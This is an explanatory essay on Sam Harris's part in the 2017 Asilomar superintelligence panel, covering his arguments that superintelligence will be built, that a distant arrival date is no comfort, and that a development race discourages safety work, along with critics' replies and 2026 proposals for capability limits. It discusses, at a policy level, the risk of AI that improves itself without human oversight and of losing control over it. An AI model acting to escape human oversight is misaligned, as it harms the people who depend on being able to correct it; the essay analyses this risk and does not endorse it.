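# Sam Harris on the superintelligence panel at the 2017 Beneficial AI conference

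## The panel and how Harris came to be on it

On Saturday, 7 January 2017, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris sat on a panel about superintelligence at Beneficial AI 2017, a conference at Asilomar, a hotel and conference ground in Pacific Grove, California. Most of the other eight panelists were AI researchers, philosophers or founders of technology companies, and the physicist Max Tegmark moderated. Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, had asked the panelists what would probably happen if people succeeded in building human-level AI, and what they would like to happen. They talked for about an hour.

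The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The panelists expected human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), to come first. AGI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Neither existed in 2017, though the best programs beat people at single tasks, such as the board game Go. Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. It might take days, years or decades, and people in the field call a quick takeoff "hard" and a slow one "soft".

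### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and several others to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale catastrophe. Its first conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tegmark explained why he organized it in *The Scouts* (2025), an episode of the podcast series The Last Invention. He said that people outside AI research, including Bostrom, were voicing fears about AI, while researchers either gave the matter no thought or worried that such talk would hurt their funding. The two groups hardly spoke to each other, so Tegmark invited both to a beach hotel. To encourage them to come, he included a photograph of a man digging his car out of the snow.

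The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a participant's words without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015). Before the meeting ended, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research. The sequel, at Asilomar, opened with a two-day workshop where the institute's grantees reported on their progress.

Harris had been in San Juan too, although the official participant list, in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), does not include him. *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, named him as an attendee, and a commenter was puzzled not to find him on the list. In *A Conversation with Max Tegmark*, a podcast episode released that September, Harris (2015) recalled that he and Tegmark had met at the San Juan conference. According to the transcript, *The Multiverse & You (&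 You & You & You…)* (Harris, 2016), he arrived there as "an utter novice". He told Tegmark that he had more or less ignored AI because he had accepted the rumour that the field was a dead end. Then he heard Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking voice their worries about it.

After San Juan, he began discussing the subject in public. He recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* to his listeners. The website Edge, which puts one question a year to a large group of intellectuals, published his answer to its question on thinking machines, *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (Harris, 2015). In 2016 he gave a TED talk on whether people can build AI without losing control of it. By the time of Asilomar, he had been thinking about superintelligence for about two years. He was a commentator with degrees in philosophy and neuroscience and had never worked in AI.

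The organisers were looking for outsiders. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) that he tried to decline his own invitation, saying he was totally unqualified, and the organisers assured him that they wanted people from many fields. He shared a car from the airport with two computer scientists, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and a United Nations chemical weapons inspector. It probably also helped that Harris already knew Tegmark and that his podcast brought the subject to people who would never read a technical paper.

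### The session and the people on stage

The 2017 conference was held in Pacific Grove. Geneticists had gathered there in 1975 to discuss whether their work might end up harming the world, as Metz (2018) noted in the New York Times article *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. The conference proper ran from a reception on the evening of Thursday, 5 January, to lunchtime on Sunday. The schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) set aside Friday for economics and law, Saturday morning for whether and how anyone would build human-level AI, and Sunday for policy and ethics.

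The Saturday session from three to six in the afternoon was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind, Bostrom and Tallinn were scheduled to give talks. Harris's panel came next, followed by a second panel, which included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, on what technical researchers could do to improve the odds. This division suited Harris, who was not a specialist, because he only had to say what he expected and hoped for, not how to make a machine safe.

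The nine panelists were:

- Nick Bostrom, philosopher at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute
- David Chalmers, philosopher of mind at New York University
- Sam Harris
- Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014
- Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google and author of *The Singularity Is Near*
- Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, who had helped to found OpenAI in 2015
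- Stuart Russell, computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook
- Bart Selman, computer scientist at Cornell
- Jaan Tallinn, founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute

Conn's schedule gives an affiliation for everyone on the panel except Harris.

The panel was hardly a cross-section of opinion in AI, which may partly explain its near-unanimity that afternoon. Seven of the nine members, including Harris, had been at the Puerto Rico meeting; only Chalmers and Kurzweil were new. There were doubters at Asilomar. Metz reported that Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had been in the group that tried over dinner in 2014 to talk Musk out of his fears. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence would later dismiss worry about superintelligence as a fringe position among AI scientists. Both spoke on Saturday,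 but on the morning panel about building human-level AI.

### The opening round

Tegmark began by asking the panelists whether superintelligence was possible, whether it would happen, and whether they would want it to. They could answer "yes", "no" or "it's complicated". This took up the first three minutes, according to *AI Superintelligence* (Pepping, 2017), a short post that introduces the recording.

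On the first question, the panelists agreed that superintelligence was possible. This is a fairly weak claim, since it requires only that the laws of physics do not forbid such a machine and that engineers could in principle match human intelligence. The second question asked for a prediction. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think* reports that nearly everyone again said yes without hesitating. Bostrom, who had written a book on the subject, said "probably".

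Harris said yes, and the only thing he could see preventing superintelligence was a catastrophe or other world-changing event. This position leaves no room for people trying for a very long time and failing, or deciding to stop. But it includes no date, so a slow decade in AI research would not count against it. Musk made a similar remark later in the session: "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending."

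Most people who wrote about the round remembered a joke by Musk, but they disagree about when he made it. In Metz's version, Tegmark asked whether superintelligence was possible, the panelists answered "Yes" one after another, and Musk said "No", which drew laughter from an audience that knew his views. The Marketing AI Institute puts the joke at the second question, whether superintelligence would happen. In 33rd Square's *A Super-Powered Panel Discusses Superintelligence* (2017), Musk jokes later still, when Tegmark asks about timing. Perhaps he did it more than once. The joke matters little, but the conflicting accounts are a reason to be careful with short summaries of this panel. Neither Metz nor the Marketing AI Institute reported how the panelists answered the third question.

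Tegmark then asked how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take. Several panelists said years, while Musk thought it could be a matter of days. These guesses are only about the length of the takeoff, so a person could think human-level AI was a century off and still expect a takeoff of days. Selman added that machines would pass people in some areas well before others, which makes it harder to say when a takeoff begins.

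Pepping lists the topics for the rest of the hour as timescales, ways of slowing things down, risks and what to do about them, and finally the upsides. Big Think reported that Harris acknowledged he was speaking from outside the field. About sixteen minutes in, he made his argument about distant dates. He also spoke about the benefits of more intelligence, including cures for disease. Kurzweil doubted that technologists could solve the problem by technical means alone, because a perfectly safe AI could still arrive in a badly run society. Musk wanted the panel to work out what kind of world with superintelligence they would like to live in. Towards the end, he gave his own answer, which was a fast connection between brains and computers, together with AI that was available to anyone, so that no small group could use it to rule the rest. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company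 that set out to build the connection.

### What record there is

The conference was private, and participants were under what the organisers called a "FrieNDA", a pun on the non-disclosure agreement. Conn explained that the institute would post videos and slides only with the speaker's approval, though it expected to post almost everything. It also discouraged attendees from writing up who had said what, so that people could speak without worrying about being reported. Alexander kept to this, and his long write-up gives general impressions and attributes hardly any remarks to named people.

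The main evidence for what Harris said is the recording, which he posted on his website on 30 January 2017 under the title *Superintelligence* (2017), with a list of the panelists and no commentary. The written accounts are useful mainly as a guide to the recording. Big Think's quotations from Harris deserve more trust than its paraphrases, because the quotations have timestamps and can be checked, while the article wrongly places DeepMind, which was a London company owned by Google, at MIT.

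### The Asilomar AI Principles

The conference also produced 23 guidelines for AI research and policy. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how they were written. The organisers collected existing proposals on how to manage AI, condensed them into a list and sent it to attendees for comment before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups debated the revised list, sometimes producing several rival versions of one principle. The organisers then surveyed all participants on every version and kept only those with at least 90% support.

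Such a high threshold favours wording that few people can object to. Alexander thought most of the drafts were generic platitudes, although he heard that some tables had nearly come to blows over them. The finished list runs from research funding through privacy and human control to five "longer-term issues". Only the last principle mentions superintelligence by name. Under that principle, people should build it only to further ethical ideals that most of the world shares, and it should benefit everyone rather than one state or company.

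Nine people on the panel had agreed that superintelligence was possible. In the nineteenth principle, the conference as a whole went only as far as saying that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do. Even this bothered Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed the principles. He agreed with the sentence as written, but he thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, and that this suggestion would distract people from nearer problems such as job losses. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the opposite view and argued that people working on AI safety should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do.

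The fifth principle, "Race Avoidance", matters most for Harris's arguments. It reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." A race here is a competition between companies or states to build advanced AI first, which rewards whoever spends least time on safety. The principle provides no body to check that rivals cooperate and no guidance for a team whose competitor refuses. The eighteenth principle, on arms races, concerns lethal autonomous weapons. In 2025, Tegmark told The Last Invention that it was "very depressing" to see how some of the principles had aged.

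The Future of Life Institute counts 5,720 signatures on the document, including 1,797 from researchers in AI and robotics. Harris signed it, as did Hassabis, Russell and Musk.

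## Why Harris thought superintelligence would be built

Harris told the panel that superintelligence would come unless a catastrophe prevented it. He had given his reasons in a TED talk the year before. Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told the doubters in his audience that they had to find something wrong with one of three assumptions. Davey (2016), in *Sam Harris TED Talk*, summarised the talk for the Future of Life Institute three months before the panel met, so the organisers presumably knew the argument. The assumptions are its premises:

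1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines.
3. People are not at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

If all of these are true, Harris argued, people will eventually build machines far more intelligent than themselves.

Harris thought the claim about information processing was more than an assumption, because machines already beat people at narrow tasks and the brain proves that ordinary matter can think flexibly about many subjects. In his answer for Edge, he had described the brain as 1,200 cubic centimetres of "salty porridge". If ordinary matter can think this way, no law of nature prevents a computer from doing so too, though that leaves open how hard such a computer would be to build.

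Harris's argument that machines would reach the human level depended on steady improvement. He said that the speed of progress made no difference. Engineers only had to keep making progress, even without exponential growth or Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

The argument depends on Harris's claim that people are not near the peak of intelligence. If they were, there might be nothing above human-level AI to build. Harris drew a line representing intelligence, with the mathematician John von Neumann near one end, the audience a little further down and a chicken below them. He thought it overwhelmingly likely that the line went on far past von Neumann. He also expected machines smarter than people to start improving themselves, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion". The argument doesn't depend on this, because superintelligence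 would still arrive, but later, if people had to make every improvement themselves.

Harris was wrong, though, that any progress at all is enough. Suppose human-level AI is 100 units away, and engineers gain 40 units in the first decade, 20 in the second, 10 in the third and so on. They never stop improving their machines, but the total never passes 80. So his argument works only if the gains don't shrink like this before machines reach the human level. The brain is proof that matter can reach that level, but not that engineers' current methods will get there.

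### Why he expected nobody to stop

In the talk, Harris asked the audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, computers stop getting better, and behind the other they keep improving until they are smarter than people. He then asked what could make computers stop improving, and suggested a nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid and, jokingly, Justin Bieber becoming president. A recession or a disappointing decade of research would not be enough, because progress would resume afterwards. The event would have to prevent improvement permanently, so it would be almost by definition the worst thing that had ever happened. He had made the same exception in 2015, when he wrote that people would go on producing better computers "unless we destroy ourselves".

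These two doors leave out the possibility that people decide to stop. Harris ruled that out. "The train is already out of the station," he said, "and there's no brake to pull." He thought intelligence was too valuable for people to stop, because it was either the source of everything they value or what they need to protect those things. He said people want to cure Alzheimer's disease and cancer and to understand the economy and the climate, so they will build better machines if they can.

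He returned to this on the panel, where, according to Big Think, he asked how much intelligence people need and whether more of it would help them solve more of their problems, such as cancer. If AI could get rid of diseases, people are already suffering from what he called the "pain of not having enough intelligence".

The remark is hopeful, since it treats cancer as a problem that a sufficiently intelligent machine might solve. That hope is also why Harris expected nobody to stop building such machines. Anyone who proposed a halt would have to tell patients and their families to wait for a cure that the machines might have found. Competition between developers adds to the pressure, but Harris's argument would hold even with only one developer.

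"No brake" is probably too strong. Before the geneticists' meeting at Asilomar in 1975, researchers voluntarily suspended some gene-splicing experiments, even though the work had great medical promise. They resumed it under safety rules soon afterwards. This counts against Harris if he meant that scientists never pause valuable work, but it fits his view that they are unlikely to give it up for good.

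Harris also moves rather quickly from a demand for cures to a demand for superintelligence. A hospital that wants a cancer drug doesn't need a machine that can also write novels and run a company. If narrow programs are good enough at medicine, people who want cures will fund those. His argument works only if general intelligence is the easiest way to get the benefits, or at least useful enough that somebody builds it anyway.

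### A million times faster

Harris also defended the claim that people are far from the peak with an argument about speed. He imagined an AI no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so the machine should think about a million times faster than the team. In one week it would do a million weeks of human-level work, or about 19,200 years, which Harris rounded up to 20,000.

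By one measure this is an underestimate, because a machine doesn't sleep. Its million weeks contain 168 million hours of work, which would take 84,000 years for a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year.

But the figure depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. One is that a machine with faster parts will think faster. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, far slower than a computer chip, but the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at the same time. If a computer needs a million steps to do what the brain does in one, its speed advantage disappears. Another assumption is that somebody can afford enough memory and electricity to run the machine at full speed.

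Another assumption is that the work consists only of thinking. A team of mathematicians might make good use of 20,000 years in a locked room, but biologists would soon run out of data and have to wait for cell cultures to grow at the usual speed. Even the mathematicians might have fewer good ideas after the first thousand years.

Harris's example doesn't depend much on the exact speed. A machine only a thousand times faster than the team would still do about 19 years of work in a week. Harris asked how people could understand, let alone constrain, a mind that made this sort of progress, and the question is nearly as hard at the lower speed. The example can't show that anyone will build the machine, because it assumes that they already have.

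### Selman's uneven process

Bart Selman accepted that superintelligence was coming, but he expected "an uneven process". "I think we'll go beyond human-level capabilities in a number of areas," Marketing AI Institute quotes him as saying, "but not in all at the same time." In an interview the following year, the Future of Life Institute's *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (2018), he said this was because machine thinking is disjointed and doesn't closely parallel human thinking. He said machines had already surpassed people in some ways, and that it was difficult to make blanket statements about when they would do so.

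Harris could agree with all of this. He grants in his talk that machines are superhuman at some tasks and not at others, and if they pass people in one area after another, they will eventually have passed them in nearly all. But Selman's point makes the line from the chicken to von Neumann a poor guide to how machines will approach superintelligence. A machine might be far better than any person at programming and still make mistakes a child would notice. And since the definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, a machine could be dangerous in a few of them long before it was superintelligent.

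### Kelly's objections

Kevin Kelly, who helped launch the magazine Wired and was its executive editor for seven years, rejected much more of the argument. His essay, The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), is dated 27 April on his own site. It had first appeared in the online magazine Backchannel, and many people shared it, according to Long Now's *The AI Cargo Cult*.

Kelly lists Harris among the very smart people who worry about AI. He also links to a video of a recent conference, almost certainly Asilomar, where he says "a panel of nine of the most informed gurus" agreed that superhuman intelligence was inevitable and not far away. But Kelly's summary is stronger than the panelists' reported answers. Bostrom had only said "probably", and the guesses of days or years were about the takeoff.

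Kelly appeared on Harris's podcast two months later, in the episode *Landscapes of Mind* (dated 30 June 2017 on Harris's website). Kelly's essay and Harris's TED talk set out their positions at length, and Harris had already answered several of Kelly's objections.

The main objection is that intelligence is not one quantity. Kelly asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, but nobody can. A squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

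This is a good objection to Harris's drawing, but it weakens his conclusion less. Suppose a mind's abilities are a list of scores, one for each kind of thinking. Often neither of two minds is ahead on every score, as with the squirrel and the person, and then it makes no sense to ask which is smarter overall. But if one mind scores higher on everything, it is smarter in a clear sense, even without a single scale. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires roughly this.

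So Kelly also has to show that no machine could be ahead of people in every ability. He argues that engineers always face trade-offs, and that a general-purpose machine will do each job worse than a specialised one. He points out that machines as a class can outrun and outlift people, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. The comparison with specialised machines seems beside the point, because a superintelligence only has to be better than people. Trade-offs are also tightest when resources are fixed, and a data centre doesn't have to fit inside a skull as the brain does. The example of physical machines is better evidence for Kelly, since two centuries of industry had not produced a machine that could do everything a human body does.

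Kelly also doubts that silicon can do what brain tissue does. In theory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, but only with unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. Kelly infers that a machine on "dry silicon" will think differently from a human. Harris can accept this, because he never said that the machine would think like a person. Kelly compares such machines to aircraft, which fly in a way that no animal does, but aircraft also fly faster than any bird. His point about time does count against the figure of 20,000 years, because that figure depends on how efficiently a computer can do the brain's work.

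Kelly argues against people who believe that intelligence can grow forever and exponentially, but Harris had claimed neither. Harris's argument requires only that the limit be well above von Neumann's intelligence, and he had said that slow progress would be enough. Kelly also asks what evidence there is that people are not already at the maximum, which challenges Harris directly. Harris had little evidence to offer beyond the range of ability among people and animals. His speed example supports him better, and Kelly partly concedes it. In The Technium, Kelly lists about two dozen kinds of mind that might be superior to ours in some way. The first is a human mind that is just faster, which he calls the easiest to imagine.

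When Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress, Kurzweil wrote that AI improves one level at a time and each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. He remained comfortable with his forecast of 2029. If he is right about these requirements, progress depends on resources that keep growing very fast, and gains could shrink once that growth slows.

Kelly's last objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. His example is also cancer. Nobody can find out how a cell ages just by reading and thinking about everything ever published. Researchers have to do experiments, which can go no faster than the cell's metabolism allows. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than the real thing only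 because they leave something out. Kelly argues that inventing a smarter mind also takes trial and error. He accepts that AI would speed up science considerably. His objection seems right to me as a criticism of Harris's hopes for medicine, but even if Harris is far too optimistic about cures, he could still be right that people will build superintelligence in pursuit of them.

Kelly ended by admitting that he could be wrong and that the chance of a superhuman AI was above zero. He compared it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern policy. He also agreed that engineers should try to give AI values that match ours. Harris thought superintelligence was the default outcome and Kelly thought it was a remote possibility, so they disagreed mainly about how much attention society should give the problem.

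Events in 2026 have supported Harris's view more than Kelly's, though not on every point. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians had checked it with several programs by the next day. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machine intelligence would level off well below ours. Still, Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), and Kelly had predicted that people and machines would solve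 problems together. Mathematics is also the subject in which thinking alone achieves the most. Computers can check a proof of any length without waiting for a physical process, whereas doctors testing a new cancer drug have to give it to patients and wait, often for years, to see whether they live longer.

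## Why Harris said a distant date is no comfort

Harris's argument that people will build superintelligence includes no date, so someone could accept it and still not worry. About sixteen minutes into the recording, he addressed people who reason this way. Big Think quotes him as saying that they find it "totally consoling" to think superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, but that they are assuming they "know how long it will take to build this safely" and have enough time. He called this the "illusion that the time horizon matters".

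In the TED talk, Harris had been blunter and called any appeal to the time horizon "a total non sequitur". It bothered him that AI researchers were the ones offering this reassurance, and he quoted one who had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He also showed the audience 50 years laid out in months, and pointed out how long the iPhone had existed and how long *The Simpsons* had been on television, which was already more than half that time.

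### The argument in numbers

Harris didn't put the argument as a formula, but it is easy to do. Let T be the number of years until superintelligence, S the number of years of work it takes to make it safe, and D the number of years before people start that work. They finish in time only if

T ≥ S + D

Someone who says "don't worry, it's 50 years away" has given a value for T but not for S or D, and T alone doesn't show whether people will finish in time. This argument is correct as far as it goes.

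Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is 50 years away and that the work of making it safe is equally likely to take 10, 25 or 60 years. If people start now, they have a two in three chance of finishing in time. If they relax and start 30 years late, they have 20 years left, which is enough only if the work takes 10 years, so their chance falls to one in three.

But the same numbers show that Harris overstated his point. If T is 100 instead of 50, people who start now finish in all three cases, and so do people who start 30 years late. So the time horizon does matter, and anyone who learns that superintelligence is further off than they thought has a reason to worry less. "Illusion" would be the right word only if people used all the extra time to put off the work. For example, if they always start when superintelligence seems to be 20 years away, they get about 20 years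 whether T is 50 or 500. Harris probably had something like this in mind, since he was complaining about people who hear a distant date and stop thinking about the problem.

The argument also does not establish how large S is, and Harris said only that nobody knows. If a year of engineering is enough to make superintelligence safe, starting late does little harm.

It also doesn't follow that early work is useful, which is the serious point behind the joke about Mars. An engineer in 1950 who wanted to make today's AI safe would hardly have known where to begin. Suppose that 10 of the 25 years of work require experiments on a machine close to human level. However early people start, they can do only the other 15 years of work before such a machine exists. To answer the joke, Harris needs some slow safety work that people can begin before they know what the machine will look like. Training researchers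 is one plausible example.

### How long the takeoff lasts

Work that has to wait for a human-level machine may have to be done during the takeoff. 33rd Square reports that Musk guessed the takeoff might last only days, that several other panelists said years, and that Tegmark remarked that the difference was huge. On a forecast of 50 years, a takeoff of days instead of years hardly changes T, but it largely determines how long people can experiment on a machine like the one they fear. If that work still needs 10 years, a three-year takeoff is too short, and in a takeoff of days they would get almost nothing done.

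Kurzweil made a remark on another subject that supports Harris's argument. People dismiss every advance in AI as not really AI, he said, and they will do the same with AGI. When the controversy dies down, "we will realize that it's been around for a few years." If so, even a takeoff of several years might give little warning, because people would spend those years arguing about whether it had begun.

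The published accounts give no evidence for either guess about the takeoff, but there is some now. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that the company's model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. People who expect a fast takeoff have in mind a machine that takes over the work of improving itself. This change took months, longer than the days Musk guessed but shorter than the decades Harris's opponents were counting on. However, a share of research work isn't a measure of intelligence, and the company's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate.

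### Why developers might not wait

Harris borrowed an analogy from Stuart Russell, who later sat on the panel with him. In it, an alien civilisation sends a message saying that it will arrive in 50 years and that people should get ready. Nobody would wait calmly. The analogy makes it look foolish to put off preparing, but the aliens would arrive whatever people did, whereas people have to build superintelligence themselves. If developers refused to finish the machine until they had made it safe, they would always have enough time, because its arrival would be delayed for as long as necessary. So Harris also needs to explain why they wouldn't wait.

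In the TED talk, Harris's reason was the race to build superintelligence. He said that being six months ahead of the competition is like being "500,000 years ahead, at a minimum". The figure comes from his assumption that the machine thinks a million times faster than people, so it is open to the same doubts. It also depends on the leader's machine running at full speed from the first day and on no rival having one yet. At a thousand times human speed, the lead would be 500 years, still enough to frighten a rival government. Harris thought that even rumours of such a machine might make people "go berserk". Davey took this to mean that they might rush to build their own or attack whoever was about to succeed.

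Harris argued that people in a race do whatever is easiest first. His example was making AI safe by connecting it directly to people's brains. Building a superintelligence is probably easier than building one and also completing the neuroscience needed to merge with it, so the superintelligence would come first. This counts against Musk's hope, later in the panel, for a fast link between brains and computers. It also applies to safety in general, because a developer who takes care to make AI safe has more work to finish than one who doesn't.

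Harris doesn't mention a race in his published remarks from the panel. Those remarks are only a few sentences from an hour of conversation, so he may have brought it up at another point. Demis Hassabis was the panelist who discussed it at length.

### What the panel proposed

Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* has the fullest quotations from the panel on how to slow things down, in a rough transcription. Hassabis said that the most capable developers should agree on safety procedures, or agree to verify their systems even if that took three years. When asked for a core challenge, he chose coordination. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut safety work because it adds nothing to what the AI can do and may hold it back. He expected coordination to be hardest among national governments.

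This is the right kind of answer to Harris, because an agreed wait moves T. If three years of safety work remain and everyone waits three years, they finish in time. If 20 years remain, they have to give up more by waiting, and anyone outside the agreement has longer to overtake them. Hassabis didn't say how to deal with a developer who refused. He was running one of the leading laboratories, so the pressure he described applied to his own company.

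Bostrom thought the speed of AI progress would be very hard to change because there were "big forces pushing on it". He preferred to make sure that whoever got there first had enough of a lead to slow down for a few months. He had suggested this in his talk that afternoon, which *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists as "Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem". The advantage of his proposal is that rivals don't have to agree to anything, but the leader has to know it is ahead and be willing to give up part of its lead. A few months is also very little time if years of work remain. And if Harris was right about how much a six-month lead matters, a large lead would make rivals panic. The proposal is also hard to combine with Musk's wish for AI that anyone could have, since a developer that shares its best system no longer has much of a lead.

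Kurzweil pointed out that a perfectly safe AI could still arrive in a badly run society, which makes Harris's problem harder. Kurzweil's example was a totalitarian government, either in one part of the world or over all of it. On this view, the work that S measures includes political reform, which may well take longer than the engineering. Harris had similarly warned in the TED talk that even a perfect machine might leave a few trillionaires on magazine covers while everyone else was "free to starve". Kurzweil's warning is also a problem for anyone who wants to stop the race by force, because an authority that could halt every developer on Earth would be dangerous if a tyrant controlled it.

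The economist Erik Brynjolfsson then asked the panelists whether AI would let whoever was ahead pull further ahead. In the last remarks transcribed, a speaker, apparently Musk, said that AI was a public risk like aircraft, cars and drugs and that government would have to regulate it, though he found regulators "a bit of a buzz kill". Unlike a voluntary agreement, regulation can force a reluctant company to wait, but it doesn't apply to companies in other countries.

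### Harris in 2025 and 2026

In recent years Harris has had less need to argue with people who expect superintelligence in 50 or 100 years. In *Countdown to Superintelligence*, Harris (2025) interviewed the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about what superintelligence might do over the next decade. Researchers also offer fewer reassurances now. In *Making Sense with Sam Harris*, an episode of his podcast, Harris said that the people building and funding AI "are telling us we're in coin-toss land".

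Sam Harris returned to the time horizon in April 2026, in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future*, a conversation with Tristan Harris (no relation), a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. They discussed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who paid little attention to the danger for years and then became one of the best-known people warning about it. Sam Harris attributed the change to Hinton suddenly seeing the time horizon collapse. According to the transcript in The Singju Post (2026), he said this had "always been a non sequitur" from his point of view.

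This is unfair to Hinton. In the example above, if T falls from 50 to 20, people who start now finish in time in only one of the three cases, instead of two. Someone who sees the date move that much closer should worry more, even if they have learned nothing new about safety. Harris's only reasonable complaint is that Hinton worried so little before.

Harris now suggested that a two-month lead might be enough to "basically win the world". He thought people found the fear of losing to China most compelling, and asked, "How do we become slow and careful under those conditions?" He said that Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI had once been as worried as anyone, and that both were now in the race.

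Harris has also become gloomier about coordination. In 2016 he wanted something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and build AI that shares people's interests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most* (2020), he said that people couldn't do anything that required cooperation because they couldn't agree on basic facts. By 2026 he thought that a Chernobyl-scale disaster "might be the best-case scenario", because it could get American and Chinese leaders to negotiate.

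His own remarks from 2020 give reason to doubt this. The covid pandemic was frightening and affected every country, yet he complained that people couldn't agree about it even as the virus was "coming in through the doors and windows". An AI disaster might frighten governments into talks, or it might convince each government that it has to get ahead.

Tristan Harris was more hopeful and pointed out that enemies have often cooperated when it was in their interest. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox during the Cold War, and India and Pakistan agreed in 1960 to share the Indus rivers. That treaty survived several wars before India suspended it in 2025. A river's flow is probably easier to check than what a company is training in its data centre. Harris also wanted governments to ban AI that improves itself with no people involved. The Asilomar conference's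 twenty-second principle had asked only for strict safety and control measures on such systems.

### Limits instead of dates

In late 2026 two leading companies made proposals that address the problem Harris raised. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew.

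Developers can follow such a rule without knowing T or S. If they all follow it, none takes the next step until its safety work is done, whether that takes one year or forty. The rule deals with Harris's objection better than any forecast could, as long as developers can tell when their safeguards are good enough.

They also need a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words (strictly, pieces of words). Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed perplexity as one candidate among several. He quotes someone at METR, an organisation that evaluates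 AI models, who thought it a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep getting more out of the same amount of computing.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss measures a model before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still make its model far more capable in the second stage.

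Enforcement is a bigger gap. As Constantin notes, OpenAI's post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems, which would help with checking at one company. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A leading developer can evidently pause before its rivals do, but it risks falling behind them, which is why OpenAI wants every company to follow the same rules.

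## How the panel and Harris's position were received

David Chalmers, who sat on the panel with Harris, describes the Asilomar session as "very male and very crowded" in *conversations, debates, and panels*, a list of his recorded appearances on his website. He adds, "Despite the cast, it didn't really work," but doesn't explain why. The crowding was probably part of the reason, since nine people sharing an hour get less than seven minutes each, even with no time set aside for the moderator or audience. Chalmers comments on the panel as a whole and doesn't give an opinion of Harris's arguments.

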